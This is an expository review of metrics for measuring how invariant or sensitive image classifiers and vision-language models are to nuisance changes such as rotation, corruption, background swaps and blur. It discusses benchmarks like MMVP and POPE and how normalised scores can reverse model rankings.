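Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, propose a measure that uses no labels. For invariance, it is

E(f, G) = (1 / |D||G|) · Σ_x Σ_g m( f(gx), f̂(x) ).

G is a set of transformations, for example the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, and D is the set of test images. The tester feeds all eight versions of an image to the model, takes the average output f̂(x), and measures each output's distance m from that average. A score of zero means that the transformations don't change the output.

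How invariant a network appears depends on which output the tester measures. In the final class probabilities, untrained networks with random weights were far more invariant to rotation than trained networks, including those with rotation built into their design. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that untrained networks don't react much to their input. But in the features that the last layer receives, the untrained networks were the least invariant.

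For features, they also divide the score by the average distance between the features of different images. Otherwise, the score would depend on the scale of the features, which, like the scale of the logits, can change without affecting any answer.

The division solves that problem, but a score can now improve just because the features of different images have moved apart. Kvinge and colleagues saw this when they measured distance by the angle between feature vectors. Networks with built-in rotation kept the eight versions of an image closer together than ordinary networks did, but the ordinary networks spread different images further apart and got the better normalised score. With straight-line distance, the networks with built-in rotation scored better. Ranking networks by this measure therefore also requires agreeing on how to measure distance.

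### Dividing by another model's errors

Dividing by ordinary variation is an older idea than these tests. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2009 measure by Goodfellow and co-authors for single units inside a network. It divides how often a unit is active across altered versions of chosen images by how often it is active across images in general. The threshold for counting a unit as active is set so that each unit is active on 1% of ordinary images, which prevents a unit from scoring well by always being active. A unit that stays active on 40% of the altered versions scores 40. But the network's score averages only its best units, and Quiroga and colleagues object that there is no method for deciding how many to include.

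Whole models need a different reference. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, apply 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Fog obscures objects more than a change in brightness does, so they divide a model's error E by the error of AlexNet on the same images:

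CE = Σ_s E_s(model) / Σ_s E_s(AlexNet).

The sum runs over the five strengths s. The average over the 15 kinds of damage, as a percentage, is the model's mean corruption error, which is 100 for AlexNet itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on undamaged images:

Relative CE = Σ_s (E_s(model) − E_clean(model)) / Σ_s (E_s(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)).

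The two versions can rank real models differently. VGG-11 does better than AlexNet on mean corruption error, with 93.5, but worse on the relative score, with 123.3. It is right more often on damaged photographs, but its error rises more from a much lower starting point on clean ones (31.0% against AlexNet's 43.5%). The relative score better describes how far the output moves, but it favors models with little accuracy to lose. A classifier that guesses at random gets a perfect score of zero because damage doesn't lower its accuracy.

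Replacing AlexNet with another baseline could change the order of two models with different strengths when their scores are averaged across kinds of damage, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do. The choice can't change the order on a single kind of damage, because every model's error is divided by the same number, but it does set how much each kind counts in the average. One percentage point of error counts twice as much for a kind of damage on which AlexNet's error is 40% as for one on which it is 80%.

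### Dividing by sensitivity to noise

A model's own reaction to some other change can also serve as the reference. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compare smooth distortions, which bend an image slightly as if it were printed on rubber, with random noise of the same pixel size:

R = ⟨ ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² ⟩ / ⟨ ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² ⟩.

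τx is the bent image, x + η is the noisy image, and the brackets denote a typical value over images and changes. When R = 1, bending changes the network's output as much as noise does. R was near 1 for every network before training. After training, it was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern networks but had risen above 1 for a simple fully connected network.

The following numbers are invented to show how the division can reverse a ranking.

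| Invented model | Movement under bending | Movement under noise | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| K | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| K, retrained | 0.06 | 1.20 | 0.05 |

Bending moves J's output only a third as far as K's, so J is better by raw movement. K is better by R, because bending moves its output far less than noise does, while J's output hardly moves under either. If J is close to a constant classifier, the ranking by R is more useful. But retraining K halves its R without making its output any steadier under bending. R falls only because K has become more sensitive to noise, which is itself a fault.

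Real networks behave somewhat like the retrained K. Petrini and colleagues found that training on more images always made networks more sensitive to noise, while their sensitivity to bending rose in some cases and fell in others. Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, R correlated at 0.97 with test error on logarithmic scales, and the error was roughly 0.2 times the square root of R, so an R of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2%. Neither kind of sensitivity alone predicted the error nearly as well.

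This close match is scientifically interesting, but it makes R less useful for choosing between models, because ordinary accuracy already ranks them in almost the same order. R also compares two changes that preserve meaning, so J and K could both ignore the stroke that turns a 3 into a 5 without the table showing it.

### Dividing by the largest possible gap

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, add noise either to the object in a photograph or to its background. Let a_fg be the model's accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg its accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the mean of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

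RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest gap possible with that mean, so RFS always lies between −1 and 1. A high value means noise on the object does more damage than noise on the background. The division lets testers compare a model that noise affects badly with one it hardly affects.

When accuracy is nearly perfect, however, a small difference between the two accuracies can produce a large RFS. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. With accuracies of 100% and 99%, it is 0.01/0.01, or 1, the highest possible value. A model that made no errors in either test would have no score, because the formula would give 0/0. Yet that would be the ideal result, since Moayeri and colleagues chose noise that preserves the image's content. RFS shows where a model's errors come from but doesn't measure how many it makes.

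They calculated RFS at seven noise levels for models that all labelled more than 90% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, far below that of standard ResNets, and the size of the perturbations used in that training made little difference. These networks were also among those that lost the most accuracy when backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, so their low RFS doesn't just come from the formula.

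This fits the finding that adversarially trained networks often miss edits to a digit, since a network that relies more on the background may respond less to the object. But it is only indirect evidence, because RFS can fall when a network reacts either less to the object or more to the background, and because adding noise to a bird doesn't turn it into anything else.

### Improving on one feature and worsening on another

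All these scores treat one kind of change at a time, or average over several. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, varies several features of a computer-generated scene in a planned way and tests how strongly the model's error depends on each. The measure is the F statistic from the analysis of variance:

F = (variation between groups) / (variation within groups).

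To test camera angle, for example, Sarkar sorts the test scenes into groups by angle. F is large if the average error differs a lot between groups compared with the spread within them, and around 1 if the angle has no effect.

Sarkar trained a model to outline objects instead of classifying whole images. Only the objects' material varied across the 500 training scenes, while the background, light and camera angle stayed the same. An audit found that the model's errors depended mostly on the complexity of the background. Sarkar then trained it further with extra scenes and a penalty on pairs of scenes that differed in only one unwanted feature. The penalty grew with the difference between the network's internal representations of the two scenes.

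The next table gives F before and after. The last two columns give the share of all variation in the model's error that the feature accounts for, calculated from F and the 400 scenes in the audit.

| Feature | F before | F after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 | 31% | 5% |
| Light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4% | 1% |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 | 5% | 33% |
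| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 | 1% | 40% |

A developer who checked only the background would have reported that the penalty worked very well. Sarkar calls the effect "sensitivity transfer" and suggests that when the penalty suppresses one cue, the network uses the freed capacity for other cues.

F is also a normalised score, with whatever variation remains as its denominator, so the figures don't show that camera angle now causes larger errors than before. The extra training left the model with almost no errors, raising the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Camera angle's share of the variation grew about 37-fold, but if the total variation shrank by more than that, camera angle matters less in absolute terms than it did at the start. This is quite possible, because the distance from a perfect overlap shrank 26-fold and variation here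 scales with the square of the errors.

In another experiment, Sarkar trained a classifier on images of simple shapes whose horizontal position gave away the shape. The penalty removed the dependence on position (F fell from 2.1 to 1.0), but dependence on the shape's size rose from 5.8 to 26.3. The classifier still got a quarter of the test images wrong, so the rise can't be explained by errors having almost vanished. In both experiments, extra training on the same images without the penalty gave better accuracy than training with it (79.0% against 75.1% for the shapes). Running the same audit on the networks trained without the penalty would show whether the penalty caused the shift in dependence.

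### Lost or only rearranged?

A network's output can stay the same when an object is rotated, either because an early layer discards the object's angle or because a later layer doesn't use an angle that earlier layers still represent. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposes two scores that help distinguish these cases at any layer. The equivariance score is high if the layer's response to a transformed image contains the same spatial information as its response to the original, even if that information is rearranged. The invariance score is high only if the arrangement also stays the same.

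The tester runs a batch of images and their transformed versions through the network. For each version, the layer's activations form a table with one row for each position in the image. The method reduces each table to the main patterns that explain 99% of its variation. It then looks for pairs of patterns, one from each table, that rise and fall together as closely as possible. If ρ_i is the correlation of pair i, w_i and v_i are the weights that define its two patterns, and r is the number of pairs, the scores are

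S_equiv = (1/r) · Σ_i ρ_i,

S_inv = (1/r) · Σ_i ρ_i · |cos(w_i, v_i)|.

The cosine is 1 if the two sets of weights point the same way. An implementation should first convert both sets back into image positions, because the method reduces the two tables separately, so the reduced weights may refer to different patterns or even differ in number. Without the conversion, a transformation that rearranged every position in the same way could count as perfect invariance.

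Lin and colleagues checked the invariance and equivariance scores by transforming a layer's activations directly. Both scores were close to 1 with no transformation and close to 0 with random data. Under shifts, rotations and rescaling, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Training on rotated, shifted and rescaled images raised both scores in the deepest layer, equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41. A network can therefore become more invariant to a transformation while keeping more information about it. The size of the gain in invariance is less certain, because the standard network's deepest layer scored 0.34 in one experiment and 0.28 in the other, a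 difference almost half as large as the apparent gain.

Most tests that use only outputs would miss this. But a low equivariance score does not prove excessive invariance, because a classifier that has lost information about an object's exact position may still respond correctly to every change in what the object is. The method also relies on transformations that move parts of the image, so it has no obvious use for testing changes in background or lighting.

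### Cars on clouds

Measuring how much the background affects a classifier's output requires test images in which only the background changes. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) made such images by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Li tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, with 100 images for each of the 64 combinations.

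The next table shows some of the effects, averaged over 20 of the classifiers. Each is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same objects on plain grey.

| Object | Clouds | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −4.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Dog | +0.2 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Sensitivity to background differs by class, so it is not one quantity. Background barely affects accuracy on dogs, while accuracy on aeroplanes falls by about 50 percentage points when they are in front of a building. Removing the background is also a different test from using a misleading one, since the classifiers recognised aeroplanes far better against plain grey than in front of a building.

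Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way to pair each kind of object with a different background, then tested the other half on that pairing with new photographs. Choosing the hardest backgrounds for each model separately would have given every model a different test, making the scores incomparable. Average accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one. Aeroplanes against buildings and trucks against the sea accounted for most of the drop.

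The harder test barely changed the ranking. Li found 127 pairs of classifiers on the original photographs, and 79 on the new ones, in which one classifier was reliably better across all the combinations. The order did not reliably reverse on the hardest pairing in any of them. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%, so many of these leads were probably large to begin with, and models of similar quality could still swap places.

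Pasting can affect a classifier, for example through the edges it leaves around the object. To check for this, Li pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight. Only 14 of the 20 classifiers passed on the new photographs. The check measures only the net change, so a classifier that lost 30 correct answers and gained 30 others would still pass.

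Galella and colleagues rendered whole scenes with their 3D objects, so their images have no pasted edges. Other recent test sets use image generators, including two that Li describes. CNS-Bench gradually increases a generated nuisance and tests many classifiers on it. ImageNet-D keeps only the generated images that several chosen models misclassify. Those images also lower the accuracy of other models, but a ranking that included the models used to select the images would be unfair to those models.

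Generators have their own version of the pasting problem. Sarkar built one that drew objects 30% larger in one style and 21% smaller in another. Compared with a generator that kept style and size separate, the measured dependence on style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and the measured dependence on size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A tester who didn't know about the fault would have blamed style instead of size. Sarkar could detect the fault because a perfect generator was available for comparison, but there is no such generator for photographs.

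### Is it really a nuisance?

The test's designer decides which features count as nuisances, and over what range. That decision can be wrong even for something as simple as rotation. Kvinge and colleagues left the digit 9 out of their rotation tests because an upside-down 6 looks like one. If they had kept it, a network would have scored worse for reading a 6 rotated by 180 degrees as a 9, even though people would read it that way too.

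With photographs, it is less obvious how far an image can be changed before its label stops being correct. Fawzi and Frossard bent photographs until classifiers changed their answers, and one bent picture of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, came to resemble a hen. Past some point, a model that still answers "gyromitra" is excessively invariant rather than robust, but the score counts its answer as correct. Severe changes also distinguish models best, so a tester has a reason to use more of them, even though they produce the images whose labels are in doubt.

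Backgrounds are the hardest case because they carry real information. Moayeri and colleagues found that classifiers use water to identify ships and branches to identify birds, and treat these features as spurious. They cite earlier work by Khani and Liang in which removing spurious features lowered accuracy and harmed some groups more than others. Fawzi and Frossard, by contrast, describe a network that classified a lampshade as a sea slug after a slight distortion. They suggest that it probably made too little use of the surrounding scene, which would have ruled out a sea slug.

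Both complaints are reasonable because they concern different images. When an object is large and clear, people name it correctly on any background, so the background is a nuisance by the oracle's standard. When the object is a white speck a few pixels wide, the water around it may be the only reason to call it a boat and not a plane, and changing the water to sky may change people's answer. A tester can tell these cases apart by asking people to label each object on each background. The combinations where their answer stays the same can be used for this test, and the rest for the other half of the score.

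## Do the measures carry over to models that combine images and text?

Many images now go to models that also take text. A matching model such as CLIP turns an image and a caption into two vectors (lists of numbers) called embeddings. It scores the match by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a goldfinch", and picks the caption with the highest score. A vision-language model instead passes the output of an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model, which answers questions about the image.

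In models that combine images and text, the prompt determines whether a change to the image should change the answer. Two photographs of a dog, one facing left and one facing right, have the same label if the captions name animals and different labels if they name directions. A tester therefore has to choose the prompt before asking people whether a change is semantic.

The logits may also be hidden. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) compared the logits of two possible answers in eleven open models. On three commercial models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon), they ran only the tests that use just the models' answers. Searches for metamers or level sets need gradients, so they are impossible on such models.

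The third complication is that a model can answer from common word associations instead of the image. When asked what is sitting on a pirate's shoulder, it may say "a parrot" even though the picture shows an eagle. The answer is then insensitive to the image even if the image encoder represented the eagle correctly.

### Different photographs, nearly identical embeddings

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and a second photo collection for pairs of images that CLIP barely distinguishes. They selected pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images without any text. These "CLIP-blind pairs" resemble model metamers, except that both images are natural. The researchers then inspected the pairs and wrote questions about the details that CLIP had missed, such as which way a dog is facing. The resulting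 MMVP benchmark has 150 pairs and 300 questions. Because the pairs had to differ in DINOv2, the benchmark is unlikely to test details that DINOv2 also misses.

*ESC* (2026) explains that both images in a pair come with the same question and options but need different answers. The official score counts a pair only if the model gets both right, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the image and answers "left" both times gets half of the single questions right but none of the pairs, so pair accuracy directly penalises excessive invariance.

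Publishing both figures would reveal even more. With two options, a model that gives the same answer to both images is right exactly once. If s is the share of single questions it gets right and p the share of pairs, the share of pairs on which its answer didn't change is

u = 2(s − p).

A model that answered 65% of the questions and 40% of the pairs correctly gave the same answer twice on 50% of pairs. On the remaining 10%, it changed its answer but was wrong both times. *VisionFoundry* (2026) gives both the single-image and the pair accuracy and describes single-image accuracy as commonly used, so two published MMVP scores may not be comparable because they may use different measures.

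### MMVP scores then and now

In late 2023, GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right. LLaVA-1.5, a leading open model, got 24.7%, and its predecessor LLaVA got about 6%. LLaVA's score is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that it usually gave both images the same answer. GPT-4V's score changed little when the two options were swapped (40.3%) or renamed (37.3%), so a preference for the first option doesn't explain its errors.

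Four people answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Their pair accuracy must therefore lie between 91.4% and 95.7%, depending on how many of their errors fell in the same pairs. Even at the lower figure, they scored more than 50 points above GPT-4V.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (January 2026) lists 51.3% for InternVL-3.5 (8B), 57.2% for Qwen3-VL (8B), 68.2% for STEP3-VL-10B, 70.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.0% for Seed-1.5-VL. These are probably pair scores, because 51.3% on single questions would be about chance for InternVL-3.5. If so, the best score is almost double GPT-4V's but at least 17 points below people's. If they are single-question scores, the gap to people is about 22 points.

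*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (October 2026) reports newer models' results on a different test, PerceptionBench, which covers ten visual skills. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in counting (62.4% against 52.9%) but lower in reading text (54.9% against 64.3%). These are plain accuracies, so they don't measure how often an answer stayed the same when it should have changed.

A second version of the benchmark, MMVP-VLM, tests models that match images to captions. It has nine categories of visual detail with 15 pairs each, and a model has to match both images in a pair to their captions. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 19.3%, and SigLIP, a similar model from Google with a different training objective, scored 37.8%. Tong and colleagues had selected pairs that OpenAI's model confused, which made the test harder for that model, as *un²CLIP* (2025) also notes. A fair ranking would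 therefore leave it out.

The categories are too small to rank models on individual skills. One pair moves a category score by 6.67 points, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single results at the category level. SigLIP's lead over CLIP on the whole test is 25 of 135 pairs, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Changing the caption instead of the image

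A tester can also keep the image and change the text. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, took 40,000 photographs with five human captions each and altered the captions by rule. Some alterations keep the meaning, such as adding "a photo of". Others, called flips, replace one object, colour or number with another, so that the caption no longer fits. Let s(I, c) be the model's similarity score for image I and caption c, c′ a reworded caption and c† a flipped one. The three measures are

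invariance error = average of | s(I, c) − s(I, c′) |,

sensitivity gap = average of s(I, c) − s(I, c†),

positive rate = share of flips for which s(I, c) > s(I, c†).

Invariance error is lower when a model's score changes less under rewording, while the gap and positive rate are higher when the model gives false captions lower scores. A model that gave every caption the same score would have a perfect invariance error of 0, but its gap and positive rate would also be 0. Reporting invariance error separately from the other two measures therefore exposes such a model, which would do well on many nuisance-feature metrics.

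The last column below gives the positive rate when Lee reworded each caption before flipping it.

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate | Reworded, then flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.898 | 0.865 |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 | 0.900 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.873 | 0.753 |
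| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 | 0.747 |
| SigLIP2 base, 224 | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 | 0.637 |
| SigLIP large, 384 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.538 | 0.487 |
| SigLIP base, 224 | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 | 0.494 |
| SigLIP base, 384 | 0.058 | −0.021 | 0.464 | 0.505 |

Which model is best depends on the measure. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 has the largest gap and the highest positive rate on plain flips, while EVA02-CLIP has the lowest invariance error and does best on the combined test. EVA02-CLIP's low error is partly a result of easy rewordings. When Lee changed the grammar or used synonyms, the error rose from 0.004 to 0.009, the same as for the two CLIP models.

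The positive rate also depends on the mix of flips. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored the true caption higher for 95% of object flips but only 66% of number flips, so a test set with a larger share of number flips would lower its positive rate.

SigLIP beat OpenAI's CLIP on MMVP-VLM, but here it does little better than guessing, even when the flip replaces the main object. The two studies used different sizes of SigLIP, and one varied the images while the other varied the text. Lee suggests that the training objective is responsible, because CLIP learns to rank captions against each other while SigLIP scores each image-caption pair separately. But classifying a photograph by captions also requires ranking the right caption above the wrong ones, and the SigLIP model that Tong and colleagues tested did this better than CLIP on ImageNet (82.0% against 75.5%). A mismatch between how the test prepared its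 captions and the format SigLIP requires could also produce scores near chance, and is worth ruling out before ranking SigLIP last.

A model could do well on all three measures without using the image. Replacing a word at random often makes an odd sentence, such as "a man walks his pizza". Suppose the image encoder returned the same embedding for every photograph, and the embeddings of ordinary sentences happened to be closer to it than those of odd sentences. The model would still score most of the true captions above the altered ones. Pairing the same captions with the wrong photographs would show how much of the positive rate comes from the text alone.

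### Answers that don't need the image

POPE, a popular test for vision-language models, consists of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted a random 75% of the numbers that carry the image into the language model, and accuracy fell by only about 3% for two models. With no image, accuracy fell to near chance, so the models do use the image. But a rough impression of the scene is often enough to answer correctly, since a photograph of a kitchen probably contains a cup.

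Lan and colleagues then used an image generator to replace the object in question with something unrelated, so that the right answer changed from "yes" to "no". This is close to what Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, and the share of "yes" answers is a direct failure rate:

| Model | "Yes" before | "Yes" after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 37% |
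| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 27% |

A model that always answers "no" would have a perfect failure rate of 0%, so the first column is a necessary check. Ranking the models by the drop between the columns gives the same order, although the two smaller Qwen models are then almost tied. The main uncertainty is whether the new label is correct. If a table has two cups and the generator replaces one, "yes" is still the right answer, so people should check the swapped pictures.

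Vankadaru and DuTell use another method to exclude answers that don't depend on the image. They keep a picture only if the model gives the expected answer without an image and the picture shows something else. A model that ignored the images would therefore score 0%. The eleven open models answered according to the image for 64% to 82% of the pictures. But because the models give different answers without an image, each is tested on a different set of 391 to 425 of the original 500 pictures, so small differences between models may come from the sets.

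### A score for each image

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measures how much an answer depends on the part of the image that the question asks about. The procedure picks out the main noun in the question, uses one network to find that object and another to trace its outline, and blurs the region. The Visual Sensitivity Index compares the model's probabilities for the next word (or part of a word) before and after:

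VSI = Σ_t p(t) · ln( p(t) / p_blur(t) ).

Here p(t) is the probability of the word t with the original image, and p_blur(t) is its probability with the blurred one. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if blurring doesn't change the probabilities and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. Zhang treats a VSI below 0.05 as a sign of insensitivity.

Zhang tested six open models (two versions of LLaVA, three versions of Qwen, and Idefics3) on POPE, MMVP and HallusionBench, which includes many charts and illusions. Zhang also used MMStar, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only with whole-image blur. On the first three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the questions had values below 0.05, depending on the model and benchmark. When Zhang blurred the whole image instead, the share for one Qwen model dropped from 41.5% to 6%.

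The index depends on the model's probabilities rather than on which answer it gives. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.80, VSI is 0.037, which counts as insensitive although the model clearly reacted. If it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes to "no", but VSI is 0.0008.

A low VSI isn't always a fault either. Blurring a spoon removes evidence without creating a new correct answer, and a person might still recognise the spoon by its outline. POPE also asks about objects that aren't in the image. The detector found a region to blur for more than 97% of the POPE questions, so it must have marked something else for many of the absent objects. In those cases, the model was right to keep answering "no". Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by altering only photographs that contained the object.

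The link between VSI and errors was correspondingly uneven. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate was 10.5% for the least sensitive fifth of the questions and 0% for the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, its error rate was higher for the most sensitive fifth (25%) than for the least sensitive fifth (15%).

A model can get a high VSI by reacting strongly to blur, even if the reaction has nothing to do with the object. Vankadaru and DuTell controlled for this by altering an equal area elsewhere in the image. They found that turning this other region grey barely changed the balance between the two answers, while altering the object changed it much more in most models.

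They also found that three of their models shrink every image to a small fixed size before processing it, which undoes most of the blur. Image clarity seemed to have almost no effect on those models' answers (weights between −0.01 and 0.07) until the researchers blurred the images after shrinking them (0.31 to 0.33). A ranking of models by their response to blur could therefore partly reflect their input size.

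Zhang also asked whether the image encoder had failed to detect the blur or the language model had failed to use that information. On 83 insensitive images, a simple classifier trained on the output of each model's image encoder distinguished blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time, while the model's top answer changed on only 2% to 11%. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. But guessing would be right half the time, so the gap would be about 0.4 or more even if the encoder had not detected the blur at all. The encoders did detect the blur, though this is easier than identifying the blurred object.

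### Is it the model or the image?

Zhang's most useful result for comparing models is the extent to which the same images have little influence on different models. For each pair of models, Zhang ranked the images by VSI and correlated the two rankings. The mean rank correlation was 0.40 over all 15 pairs, 0.51 over the four pairs from the same family and 0.37 over the 11 pairs from different families. The mean was 0.55 on POPE, 0.34 on MMVP and 0.32 on HallusionBench.

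Zhang's correlations are good evidence that insensitivity is a property of the images, since chance would almost never produce them. But they don't support Zhang's further conclusion that it is not a property of the models. A correlation of 0.40 means that one model's ranking accounts for only about 16% of the variation in another's. Random error in the index doesn't explain the rest, because when Zhang changed the strength of the blur, a model's ranking correlated with its own earlier ranking at 0.76 to 0.97.

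Some of the agreement may also come from the method, since all six models received the same blurred regions. Where the detector marked the wrong object or a tiny patch, there was little reason to expect any model to react, however it was trained.

A score therefore describes a model together with a set of images. The same model would look much less sensitive on HallusionBench than on POPE, so scores from different sets shouldn't appear in the same table. Even within one set, the ranking depends on the images where the models react differently, so if those are rare, the set needs to be large. Vankadaru and DuTell's results also suggest that the choice of images matters. The clarity of the image and the strength of the model's expectation both affected which answer the model gave, but together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases.

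### Multiplying error by repetition

Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, combine accuracy and insensitivity in a single number. In their test, ViewDiag, a model estimates the distance in metres between two marked regions in a photograph. The test has 1,308 questions in total and shows each pair of regions from two to ten camera positions. The true distance doesn't depend on the camera, so a good model should give the same answer every time, but a model that answers "2 metres" to every question will also do this.

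To tell these apart, the Evidence Sensitivity Score multiplies the average error in metres by the share of all answers that are the model's single most common answer:

ESS = average error × top-1 mass.

A lower score is better, despite the measure's name. A model that always gives the same answer has a top-1 mass of 1, so its whole error counts toward the score. Varied answers lower the score, and all-correct answers bring it to 0.

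| Model | Average error (m) | Top-1 mass | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| DepthLM | 5.77 | 0.039 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 | 0.194 | 1.21 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 | 0.297 | 1.90 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 | 0.401 | 2.58 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 7.79 | 0.555 | 4.32 |

LLaVA's error is only 1.7 times that of ZoeDepth, a depth estimator with no language model, but its ESS is about 95 times as high, so nearly all of the difference in ESS comes from repetition. The errors of InternVL3, MiniCPM and Qwen2-VL are too close to separate, and their order by ESS also comes mostly from how often their outputs repeat.

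Small random changes to a model's answers can hide repetition. Suppose a model answers "2 metres" every time. If it added a random number of centimetres between 0 and 99, its most common answer would make up about 1% of the total instead of 100%. Its average error would barely change, but its ESS would fall by about 99%, even though its answers still didn't depend on the images. Repetition also depends on rounding, since a model that rounds to half a metre will repeat answers more often than one that reports centimetres. Bhat and Yamasaki call the score heuristic and also report its two factors separately.

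Which model does best also depends on the choice of scenes. Among the reported results, DepthLM had the lowest error on synthetic indoor scenes, MiniCPM on real indoor scenes and ZoeDepth on outdoor driving scenes. Outdoor errors are 8 to 17 metres, compared with about 1 metre or less for real indoor scenes, so they dominate the average even though they come from less than a quarter of the questions.

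Bhat and Yamasaki also compared each model's internal activations for pairs of views that received the same answer. The activations hardly differed between views in SpatialRGPT, a model built for spatial questions, but they did differ in Qwen2-VL and DepthLM. The researchers call different activations with the same answer "decision collapse", but a model that measured the distance correctly from both positions would show this pattern too. One has to check the error to tell whether the model worked out the distance or gave its usual answer.
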